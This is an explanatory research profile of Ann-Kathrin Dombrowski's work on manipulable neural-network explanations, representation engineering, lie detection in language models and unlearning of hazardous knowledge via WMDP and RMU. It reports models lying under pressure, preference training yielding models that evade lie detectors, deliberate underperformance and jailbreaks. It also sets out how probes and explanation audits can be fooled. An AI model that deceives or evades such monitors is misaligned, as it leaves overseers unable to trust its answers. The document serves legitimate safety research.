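# Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski's research on representation engineering and model robustness

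## Who Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski is, and why explanations of neural networks can be manipulated

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski is a machine-learning researcher at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Her early papers are about explanations of neural networks' decisions, particularly how easily someone can manipulate those explanations. She has since worked on representation engineering (reading and changing a model's behaviour through the numbers it computes internally), on removing dangerous knowledge from language models, and on measuring what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Nearly all of these papers have several authors, and some have dozens.

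According to the biographical note in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024), Dombrowski took a bachelor's degree in 2014 and a master's in 2017, both in computational engineering science at RWTH Aachen, and finished a doctorate under Klaus-Robert Müller at TU Berlin in 2022. Her doctorate took a geometrical perspective on explanation methods for deep networks, according to her FAR.AI profile, *Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski*. She then moved towards AI safety. As a scholar in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, she worked under Dan Hendrycks on representation engineering and knowledge removal. She also studied how language models process information as an affiliate of the research organisation PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems).

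A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic, with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The gradient of an output describes how fast that output changes as each input number, or each parameter, changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, and so fine-tune or otherwise alter it. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's service.

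### Explanation maps

An image classifier outputs class probabilities but doesn't explain how it reached them. An explanation map helps explain the decision by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for how much it mattered. Software usually displays these scores as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which gives a pixel a high score if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. Layer-wise relevance propagation is more elaborate. It starts with all the relevance at the output and distributes it backwards through the layers, in proportion to what each unit contributed.

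People use such maps as evidence. A doctor might check whether a diagnosis was based on the lesion or on a smudge in the corner of the scan, and a bank might show that it refused a loan for financial reasons. This evidence is worthless if someone can change the map without changing the decision. Someone who submits inputs, such as a loan applicant, can do this by tampering with the input, while the system's owner can tamper with the model.

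### Changing the input

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to give one image the explanation map of another. They took an image x and a target map computed from a second, unrelated image, and searched for an altered image x′ that makes the following quantity small:

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation map, g is the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term pulls the map towards the target, and the right-hand term keeps the output close to its original value. The search uses gradient descent on the pixels, but most networks use ReLU, an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to a search that needs the gradient of a gradient.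 Dombrowski and her co-authors therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with a smooth substitute for ReLU, then tested the finished image on the original network.

They did this for six explanation methods, using 100 randomly selected images for each, on VGG-16, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Every altered image kept its classification. The median change in the output was on the order of 0.001, the maps closely resembled their targets, and the changes to the pixels were hardly visible. In one example, a picture of a dog produced the heat map of a cat picture, and in another the heat map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable on three other network architectures and a second dataset.

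The theoretical half of the paper concerns why this is possible at all. Take all the inputs for which the network gives the winning class exactly the same score. They form a surface in the space of images, and at every point of that surface the gradient stands perpendicular to it. The manipulated image lies on (very nearly) the same surface as the original. The manipulation is therefore a short walk along the surface, and at the end of the walk the perpendicular points somewhere quite different. That can only happen if the surface bends sharply. For the gradient method, scaled to unit length, Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound

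‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where p and q are two nearby points on the surface, λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest path between the points within the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The distance in the bound runs along the surface. If the surface winds, two images can be nearly identical pixel by pixel and still lie far apart along it.

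The factor β comes from the smooth substitute for ReLU, a function called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

ReLU has a kink at zero, and a surface of equal output in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus replaces the kink at zero with a smooth curve whose slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. It is almost identical to ReLU when β is large. Reducing β makes the surface bend less, which proportionally lowers the upper bound on how much an explanation can change.

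This suggests a repair that needs little extra computation. The model stays as it is, but its explanation is computed on a copy in which softplus, with β around one, replaces ReLU. Lowering β recovered the original maps from the manipulated images for all six methods, although the proof covers only the gradient. SmoothGrad, an existing technique that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, has a similar effect but needs one pass through the network for each copy, typically 10 to 50 in total. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Such attacks got considerably less close to their targets, but smoothing doesn't rule out manipulation. Another concern is that a map computed on the smoothed copy strictly explains a slightly different function from the one that made the decision.

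### Changing the model

Smoothing does not protect against the model's owner, who can manipulate explanations without changing the inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), which Dombrowski co-wrote, examines this case. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost all such lists look like static. Real pictures occupy only a small, lower-dimensional region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Training determines how a classifier behaves on the manifold but barely constrains its behaviour in directions that lead off it, whereas a gradient map includes all directions.

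The authors illustrate the consequence with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and by income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A function then converts the score into a probability. Income can add at most 0.1 to the score, while gender moves it by 1.8, so with a probability cut-off of one half, every man gets the loan and no woman does. For a model this simple, the gradient explanation is just the list of weights, and anyone who looks at it will see that the classifier discriminates against women.

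The bank now adds a feature, taxes paid, and taxes are a flat 40 percent of income. The weights on gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 0.1, 0), so the decisions stay the same. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − 1 × taxes equals zero, so the bank can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to its weights without changing their scores. It adds a thousand times that vector and gets (0.9, 400.1, −1000). For a woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, the original score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and the new one is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. Yet gender now has less than a tenth of a percent of the total weight in the explanation, and the decision seems to depend on income and taxes.

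The remedy follows from the same geometry. The vector (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to the plane in which all real applicants lie. If an auditor projects the explanation onto that plane, and so discards whatever points off it, the bank's addition vanishes:

| Weights in the explanation | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated classifier | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
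| Either one after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and an auditor who knows the tax rate would probably not need differential geometry. (They generated artificial data for it because the licences of the two real credit datasets they had first used forbade publication.) They also prove a more troubling general result. Suppose the data lie on a manifold of d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. Then for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the original on the whole manifold and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. The hard part of the proof is showing that the required function exists, and the rest is short. The D − d components of the gradient that point off the manifold are free, so they can be set equal to the target. Only the d components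 along the manifold remain wrong, and with suitable scaling each adds at most 1/D to the error. For the 784-pixel images of MNIST and FashionMNIST (handwritten digits and items of clothing), Anders and colleagues put d at 30, which gives a maximum error of about 0.04.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, and the bank can find one by fine-tuning. The authors continued training ordinary image classifiers with one penalty for changing the outputs and another for explanation maps that differed from a target map in the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps showed the 42 and had a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The authors report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. In the appendix, the losses are somewhat larger on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 92.5 percent to between 91.5 and 92.1 percent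 depending on the explanation method. An auditor who compared only test scores would still have little reason to suspect manipulation.

Projection helps here too, and it held up fairly well even when Dombrowski and her colleagues trained models specifically to manipulate the projected maps. The defence is sound in principle, but it depends on how well the auditor can estimate the manifold of natural images. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they estimated it locally by fitting a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR10 images are too sparse for this, since the nearest neighbour of a picture is usually a picture of something else. For that dataset they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and calculated the manifold's directions from the reconstruction step. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, even though the images are tiny, and they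 describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

### Training networks with steadier explanations

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, return to manipulated inputs and move the repair from the explanation into the training of the network. They start from a simpler bound than the one of 2019, which also covers perturbations that shift the output slightly. The gradient map can change by no more than the length of the path between the two inputs times the largest size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient itself changes. Anything that shrinks the Hessian should steady the explanation, and the authors propose three changes to training:

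- Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all weights towards zero. The Hessian's size is at most a sum of products of the layers' weights, so smaller weights lower the ceiling.
- Softplus in place of ReLU from the beginning of training, and not just when someone asks for an explanation.
- A penalty on the Hessian itself. An exact calculation would take one backward pass through the network per pixel, so the authors estimate the size from random vectors.

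They tested the combination on a small network for CIFAR10. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the input range to all 10,000 test images, and measured the correlation between each image's explanations before and after.

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
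| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

An ordinary network's gradient map changes greatly under noise that leaves most classifications intact, which is a reason to doubt such maps even when nobody is manipulating them. Layer-wise relevance propagation was already stable and had little room to improve. Moderate settings did not reduce accuracy, but strong ones did. Weight decay alone raised accuracy from 85.8 to 88.6 percent, but at ten and twenty times the best setting, accuracy fell to 86.1 and 81.4 percent.

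However, the test used random noise rather than a targeted attack. The 2019 attack spends hundreds of steps looking for the worst direction among thousands, and a random direction will almost never be that one. The bound also applies to deliberate attacks, but it is only an upper limit, and the experiment doesn't show how far below it an attacker would end up. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, arguing that defences that work against current attacks may fail against a more sophisticated one. Their method computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on each component of the gradient that hold for every input within a small box, and trains the network to keep those limits close together. On two financial datasets, they used the 2019 attack to compare it with other methods, including Dombrowski's softplus and Hessian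 recipe. Their method consistently resisted the attack best and was the only one to provide guarantees. It also lowers accuracy, by about two percentage points on MNIST for each 0.01 added to the width of the box in training.

Wicker and colleagues also certify explanations against changes to the model, but in their medical-image tests the guarantee covers only changes of up to 2.5 percent of each weight. They concede that beyond the certified range, some classifier that corrupts the explanation will always exist in principle. The bank changed a weight from 0 to −1000, which is far outside that range. Robust training can't protect against an owner who is free to retrain the model, because the owner decides how to train it.

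### Counterfactual explanations

A heat map can only highlight what is already in the picture. In the *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals* paper, Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier might go by size alone, and no map over the pixels would reveal it. A counterfactual explanation would, because it shows how an input would have to change for the classifier to put it in another class. For a face labelled "not blond", a good counterfactual is the same face with blond hair. Following the gradient in pixel space instead flips the label with a faint, noise-like change, since the steepest direction usually leads off the data manifold, into the region that training left undetermined and that the bank exploited. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore convert the image into the coordinates of a generative model, a network that has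 learned to turn simple random numbers into realistic images. They take gradient steps in those coordinates until the classifier reports the new class with 99 percent confidence, then convert the result back. Their preferred generator is a normalizing flow, which is exactly invertible, so the conversion loses nothing. For a well-trained flow and data that lie close to a thin manifold, they prove that the change of coordinates suppresses the part of each step that leads off the manifold. In a toy test with data on a spiral, where the distance can be measured exactly, 1,000 searches in the raw coordinates ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the manifold, against 0.01 for searches in the flow's coordinates. Flows need too much memory for very large images, so the paper offers other generators for those, with weaker guarantees.

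Generative models have since become the main way to produce visual counterfactuals (Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). But *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), which cites Dombrowski's method as a common strategy, argues that plain gradient steps in a generator's coordinates are not guaranteed to keep the search on the manifold, because they ignore how the generator stretches and bends space. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) adds that a search can stay on the manifold and still end at an adversarial example, a plausible image whose label has flipped without any meaningful change in what it shows. Neither objection refutes the theorem, which assumes a nearly perfect flow and does not say that every point on the manifold is informative. They do weaken the practical case for the method, especially for large images, where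 the generator is only approximate.

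## Reading and steering a model's internal representations, and using them to detect lies

Explanation maps and counterfactuals describe a network's decision in terms of its input. Representation engineering, which Dombrowski took up as a MATS scholar in 2023, studies the activations between input and output, mostly in language models. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long list of activations for every token. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) defines the field as an approach to transparency whose basic unit is the representation, a pattern across many activations. The aim is to understand and control how a network represents high-level concepts such as honesty or harm. Dombrowski is the tenth of the paper's 21 authors, and MATS lists two of them, her and Shashwat Goel, as alumni.

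Mechanistic interpretability also looks inside a network, but tries to reverse-engineer it from single neurons and the circuits they form. Zou and colleagues object that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. Their approach starts with a concept and searches for patterns that represent it in the activations of a whole layer. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and write that the two approaches overlap in practice.

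### Finding a direction and steering with it

The method begins with pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. To study lying, for example, Zou and colleagues take an ordinary instruction and its answer and run them through the model twice, once with a request to be honest and once with a request to be dishonest. They record a layer's activations in both runs and subtract one set from the other, which cancels what the two texts share, such as their topic. Principal component analysis then finds the line along which these differences vary most. The analysis first subtracts the average difference, which would erase a difference that always pointed the same way, so they flip the sign of every second pair. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. Extracting the direction requires no labels, but they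 use some to choose the layer and to decide which end of the line means "more honest".

To read the concept in a new text, one multiplies its activations a by the direction, and a higher value of a · v indicates more of the concept. To steer the model, one changes the activations while it is running:

- a + c·v pushes every input towards the concept, or away from it if c is negative.
- a + sign(a · v)·v strengthens whichever tendency is already there.
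- a − (a · v / ‖v‖²)·v removes the component along the direction.

With v = (1, 0) and a = (3, 1), for example, adding 2v gives (5, 1), and removal gives (0, 1).

Pushing every input towards "harmful" makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so Zou and colleagues used the second operation to strengthen refusals. Before steering, their model refused 65 percent of harmful requests disguised with hand-written jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around refusals) and 16 percent under an automated attack. Steering raised these rates to 84 and 83 percent. The share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 98 percent to 96 and 92 percent.

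A fixed direction shifts the model's activations in the same way for every input, so Zou and colleagues also compute a "contrast vector" for each input by running it with both prompts, which takes more than three times the computation. LoRRA, a variant that takes less computation, fine-tunes small additional matrices to shift the model's activations.

### The honesty experiments

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model doesn't assert false statements, while an honest one asserts what it believes. A model that repeats a misconception it has learned is untruthful but not dishonest.

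Their honesty direction distinguished held-out examples with honest instructions from those with dishonest ones more than 90 percent of the time. They then built a lie detector that adds up the scores of the middle 20 layers at each token, and tested it on scenarios that didn't instruct the model to lie. In one, a student has a D− and has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks for the grade. The model first answered D−. When the prompt added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model answered B+ and the detector's score rose. However, the detector also responded when the model only discussed lying, such as when it wrote that a grade should not be so high that it arouses suspicion. These demonstrations use selected examples, and the authors leave a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

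The main quantitative test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard scoring method picks the answer whose text is most probable under the model. Zou and colleagues compared this with prompting the model to rate how true each answer is, and with reading a truthfulness direction. The last column gives ranges because they extracted the direction from three sets of examples. The models are versions of Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion (B) parameters, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

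| Model | Standard scoring | Asking about each answer | Reading the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The authors conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model represents the right answer but gives another. For the largest model, much of the gap has a simpler explanation. The most probable continuation of a text isn't necessarily what a model would assert if asked directly, and asking a different question was enough to raise this model's accuracy from 29.9 to 59.2 percent. The 7B model is better evidence for hidden knowledge, since changing the question barely helped while reading the direction added more than 20 points.

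Steering also raised the standard scores. On the 13B model, accuracy rose from 35.9 percent to 42.4 percent with a fixed honesty direction, 47.5 percent with LoRRA and 54.0 percent with the contrast vector. The contrast vector's improvement is the paper's headline gain of 18.1 points. On the 7B model, the fixed direction added only about three points, which suggests that a direction can be far more useful for reading a model than for changing it.

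### Does the direction represent honesty?

If the honest answers in a set of examples are also calmer in tone, a direction that tracks calmness would separate honest from dishonest text just as well as one that tracks honesty. Dombrowski and Goel examined this problem in a 2023 post, *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, using pleasantness in place of honesty. Their data consist of pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting one's mask on a visit to a pet store is more pleasant than forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home. They extracted directions from Llama-2-7b-chat in six ways and ran three tests on each.

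The first test was classification. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe (a simple classifier on activations), was the most accurate, at about 83 percent. But the difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78 percent with no training data, and even random directions reached around 60 percent. The second test was steering. Dombrowski and Goel cut 500 scenarios short, had the model continue them while they added or subtracted each direction, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Most directions worked, but in later layers the one from logistic regression did clearly worse than the others. Its high classification accuracy seems to have come partly from spurious correlations, which are features that accompany pleasantness in the data but don't affect what the model writes.

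In the third test, they deleted the component along each direction and trained a new classifier on fresh examples to recover the concept. After they removed the logistic-regression or the Love–Hate direction, the classifier did as well as if nothing had been removed. Only two of the six methods passed: the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and principal component analysis on the differences within pairs. The Love–Hate direction could be used to read pleasantness and steer towards it, but removing it left nearly all the information about pleasantness in the model's activations.

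In a similar comparison by Zou and colleagues on the 13B model, the logistic-regression direction again classified best and had little or no effect on behaviour. Their honesty experiments, though, include only reading and steering, not the removal test. They show that the direction carries information about honest and dishonest text and influences the output, but not that it is *the* model's representation of honesty. Wehner and colleagues cite work that found 800 mutually perpendicular directions that all steer a model towards writing code, so successful steering can't establish that a particular direction is the model's representation of a concept. They also point out that, for honesty specifically, a prompt such as "be honest" may activate something like "the human wants me to be honest", which in a model that was trying to deceive would be very different from an intention to be honest.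 Nobody has a ground truth for where or how a model represents a concept, so researchers can't check whether they have found the right direction.

Steering also has practical weaknesses. Wehner and colleagues report that small changes in settings can make it ineffective, that neutral investigations often find concepts that cannot be steered, and that a direction that works on average can have the opposite effect on some inputs. Directions become less effective when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) differs from the one used to extract them. Steering also tends to reduce a model's general ability, usually slightly, but more as the steering gets stronger. Steering one concept can affect others too. In the 2023 experiments, steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The survey counts 18 papers in which representation engineering controlled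 behaviour better than prompting and 7 in which it did worse, but Wehner and colleagues warn that the count is biased in its favour because most of the comparisons come from papers proposing a representation-engineering method.

### How a lie forms across the layers

People generally find lying harder than telling the truth and take longer to do it. A language model performs the same amount of computation for every token, so its response time can't show whether it is lying, but the activity in its layers might. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) looked for signs of lying there in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*. They count an incorrect output as a lie only if the model gives the correct answer when instructed to tell the truth, which excludes mistakes made out of ignorance. They had zephyr-7b-beta, a small chat model, complete factual statements under instructions to lie or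 to tell the truth, and kept only the statements for which it followed both instructions successfully.

To see the prediction at each layer they used the logit lens. This technique takes the activations of an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. It gives a distribution p_l for every layer l, as if the model had to answer at that point. Dombrowski and Corlouer applied it to the last token before the answer and calculated two quantities:

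entropy at layer l = −Σ p_l(o) · log p_l(o)

distance to the final prediction = Σ p_final(o) · log( p_final(o) / p_l(o) )

Both sums run over all possible next tokens o. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the layer's prediction matches the final one.

When the model told the truth, the distance fell earlier and faster, and entropy was lower from the middle layers onwards. The pattern also appeared in two Llama models and with other wordings of the instruction. It was much weaker on a set of trivia questions where the model often didn't know the answer.

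A language model's predictions may have higher entropy when it lies because there are more wrong answers than right ones, even if lying takes no more effort. France, for example, has one capital but many other cities. A model that is certain of the right answer has an entropy of zero, while one that spreads its probability evenly over eight wrong cities has an entropy of three bits. Dombrowski and Corlouer think this explains most of the effect, and suggest testing questions with only two possible answers. Their comparison is descriptive, without statistical tests, and covers only lies that the model was told to tell. The same explanation applies to a similar observation in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), where a model told to lie about the capital of Australia first predicted Canberra, with an entropy of about 2, and two tokens later spread its prediction over New York, Sydney and Perth, with an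 entropy of about 6.

### Using a lie detector to decide which answers to review

Developers often train language models on preferences. Reviewers choose the better of two responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If a plausible lie fools the reviewers, this training rewards lying. Having an expert check every response would solve the problem but would cost too much.

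In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a compromise called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The developer trains a probe on a small set of responses with reliable labels, then runs it over the rest. Responses that the probe flags go to an expensive, trusted reviewer, and all others go to a cheap one. For their experiments, they built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the system prompt mentions that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

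The reviewers are simulated. A truthful answer has the value 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1, and the probability that the truthful answer wins is

exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

An unflagged lie therefore beats the truth about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for a flagged lie. Lying without being caught still earns the most reward. Cundy and Gleave found that such training can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on how it is done.

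In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested whether the method still works on larger models and in more realistic conditions. Dombrowski shares first authorship with Oskar Hollinsworth and, according to the paper's statement of contributions, ran most of the experiments and built the core training infrastructure and the evaluation framework. The team used five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Their detector is a logistic regression on middle-layer activations at the last token of the response. To compare sizes fairly, they held the trained models to the same small average change from their starting point.

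The main measure is undetected deception, the share of the trained model's responses that are deceptive and that the detector misses. With the detector set to catch 99 percent of lies when labelling the training data, undetected deception fell from 34 percent for the 1B Llama model to 14 percent for the 405B one. This decline with model size was robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80 percent of lies. The same trend was present but less clear for Qwen.

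Better detection only partly explains the decline. Before the final, reward-driven stage of training, each model is fine-tuned on the chosen responses, and larger models were less deceptive after this step. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this starting point mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. At lower detection rates, that preference grew with size because larger reward models learned the cheap reviewer's weakness more accurately.

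A variant called SOLiD-Defer does without the expensive reviewer and gives every flagged response a low value, whether or not it is a lie. It led to similar rates of undetected deception (roughly 10 to 20 percent when the detector caught at least 90 percent of lies).

The method's weak point is the data on which the detector is trained. In practice a developer may have no reliable labels for the task at hand and have to borrow a detector from another one. The team tried this with two other datasets: MASK, in which prompts put pressure on a model to contradict what it believes, and TrueFalseFacts, 612 simple statements of which half are false. They set each detector to catch 90 percent of the lies in DolusChat and counted how many honest responses it flagged by mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates:

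| Detector trained on | False alarms, Llama | False alarms, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not given |

Out of 1,000 honest Llama responses, the trusted reviewer would have to read 3 with the matching detector and 140 with the one trained on simple facts. For Qwen, the detector trained on simple facts would leave the reviewer reading around half of all honest responses, which defeats its purpose. The models still came out about as honest as with a matching detector, so the mismatch mainly adds to the reviewer's workload. A mismatch can arise even within one task. When the team trained the detector on text written by other models and applied it to the 8B Llama model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones when set to catch a high share of lies. Logistic regression's tendency to rely on incidental features,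 which Dombrowski and Goel had seen in 2023, would produce this kind of failure, though the 2026 experiments don't isolate the cause.

DolusChat is also an easy test of the method in one respect, because the system prompt always contains the facts that expose the lie. A monitor that only reads the conversation can therefore spot the lie easily and, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, would outperform the probe. Probes would be more valuable where the text doesn't reveal the lie, but the team has not yet tested that case. They also did not study models that write out their reasoning before answering.

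Fine-tuned lie detectors also struggle with unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied in a given transcript. They trained on half of their lie types, which included flattery, feigned incompetence and false explanations of an answer, and tested on the other half. They measured the probability that the detector ranks a random lie above a random truthful response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types seen in training, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Where a detector did transfer, the two kinds of lie were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures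 with text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose.

Hopkins and colleagues didn't test probes on activations, and they say that such methods may do better. Their labels are also uncertain, since a model playing a press officer may represent "my character would deny this" rather than "I am lying". But in their tests Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training. For lies that a reader can recognise from the transcript, a capable model that reads the text may be a better detector than a probe and easier to build.

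## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model: the WMDP benchmark and unlearning

A model can do harm by answering truthfully, for instance if someone asks it how to build a weapon. Developers have three ways to prevent this. They can train the model to refuse such requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and a jailbreak may still bring it out. They can remove the knowledge from the trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

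*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of dangerous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. Dombrowski is the eighth of the paper's 57 authors.

### How the benchmark works

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biosecurity, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a language model might help with each kind of attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

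A public test of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the WMDP questions cover proxy knowledge, which leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For example, the benchmark tests knowledge of the components of a cyberweapon.

The team dropped any question that experts considered sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged each question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. The chat model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as proxies for the sensitive ones, though only for one model and one subject.

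Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A high score may not even mean that the model has learned the facts, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing.

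### How RMU works

The unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It fine-tunes a model so that its activations go wrong on hazardous text and stay as they were on ordinary text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one fairly early layer, and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Training then reduces the sum of two terms:

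forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

M_new(t) denotes the activations at token t in the model being trained, and M_old(t) denotes those in the frozen copy. The number c sets the target size of activations on hazardous text, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text.

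Suppose a layer had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for every hazardous token is then (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, so training pushes its activations hard towards the target. If the activations of an ordinary token drift from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the retain loss is only 0.01. But with α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr, even this small change adds 12 to the total loss.

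Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. The team's experiments suggest that unusually large activations at the chosen layer are hard for later layers to process, so the model can no longer produce a sensible answer.

RMU trains on hazardous and ordinary text, but not on the benchmark's questions. The hazardous text consists of the biology papers the questions were based on and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text, since similar material could reteach the model the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

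RMU is based on the idea from representation engineering that activations encode knowledge and that changing them changes behaviour. The first version, called CUT, also borrowed the use of a steering vector, which pushed activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger and not from the direction, so the team replaced the steering vector with a random one without losing performance. An intervention on activations can therefore work even if its direction is unrelated to the concept.

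### What it removed and what it cost

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from three open-weight models. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after RMU, and guessing yields 25%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
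| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the most effective of them in biology, lowered accuracy only to 43.8 percent and reduced the MMLU score by nearly seven points.

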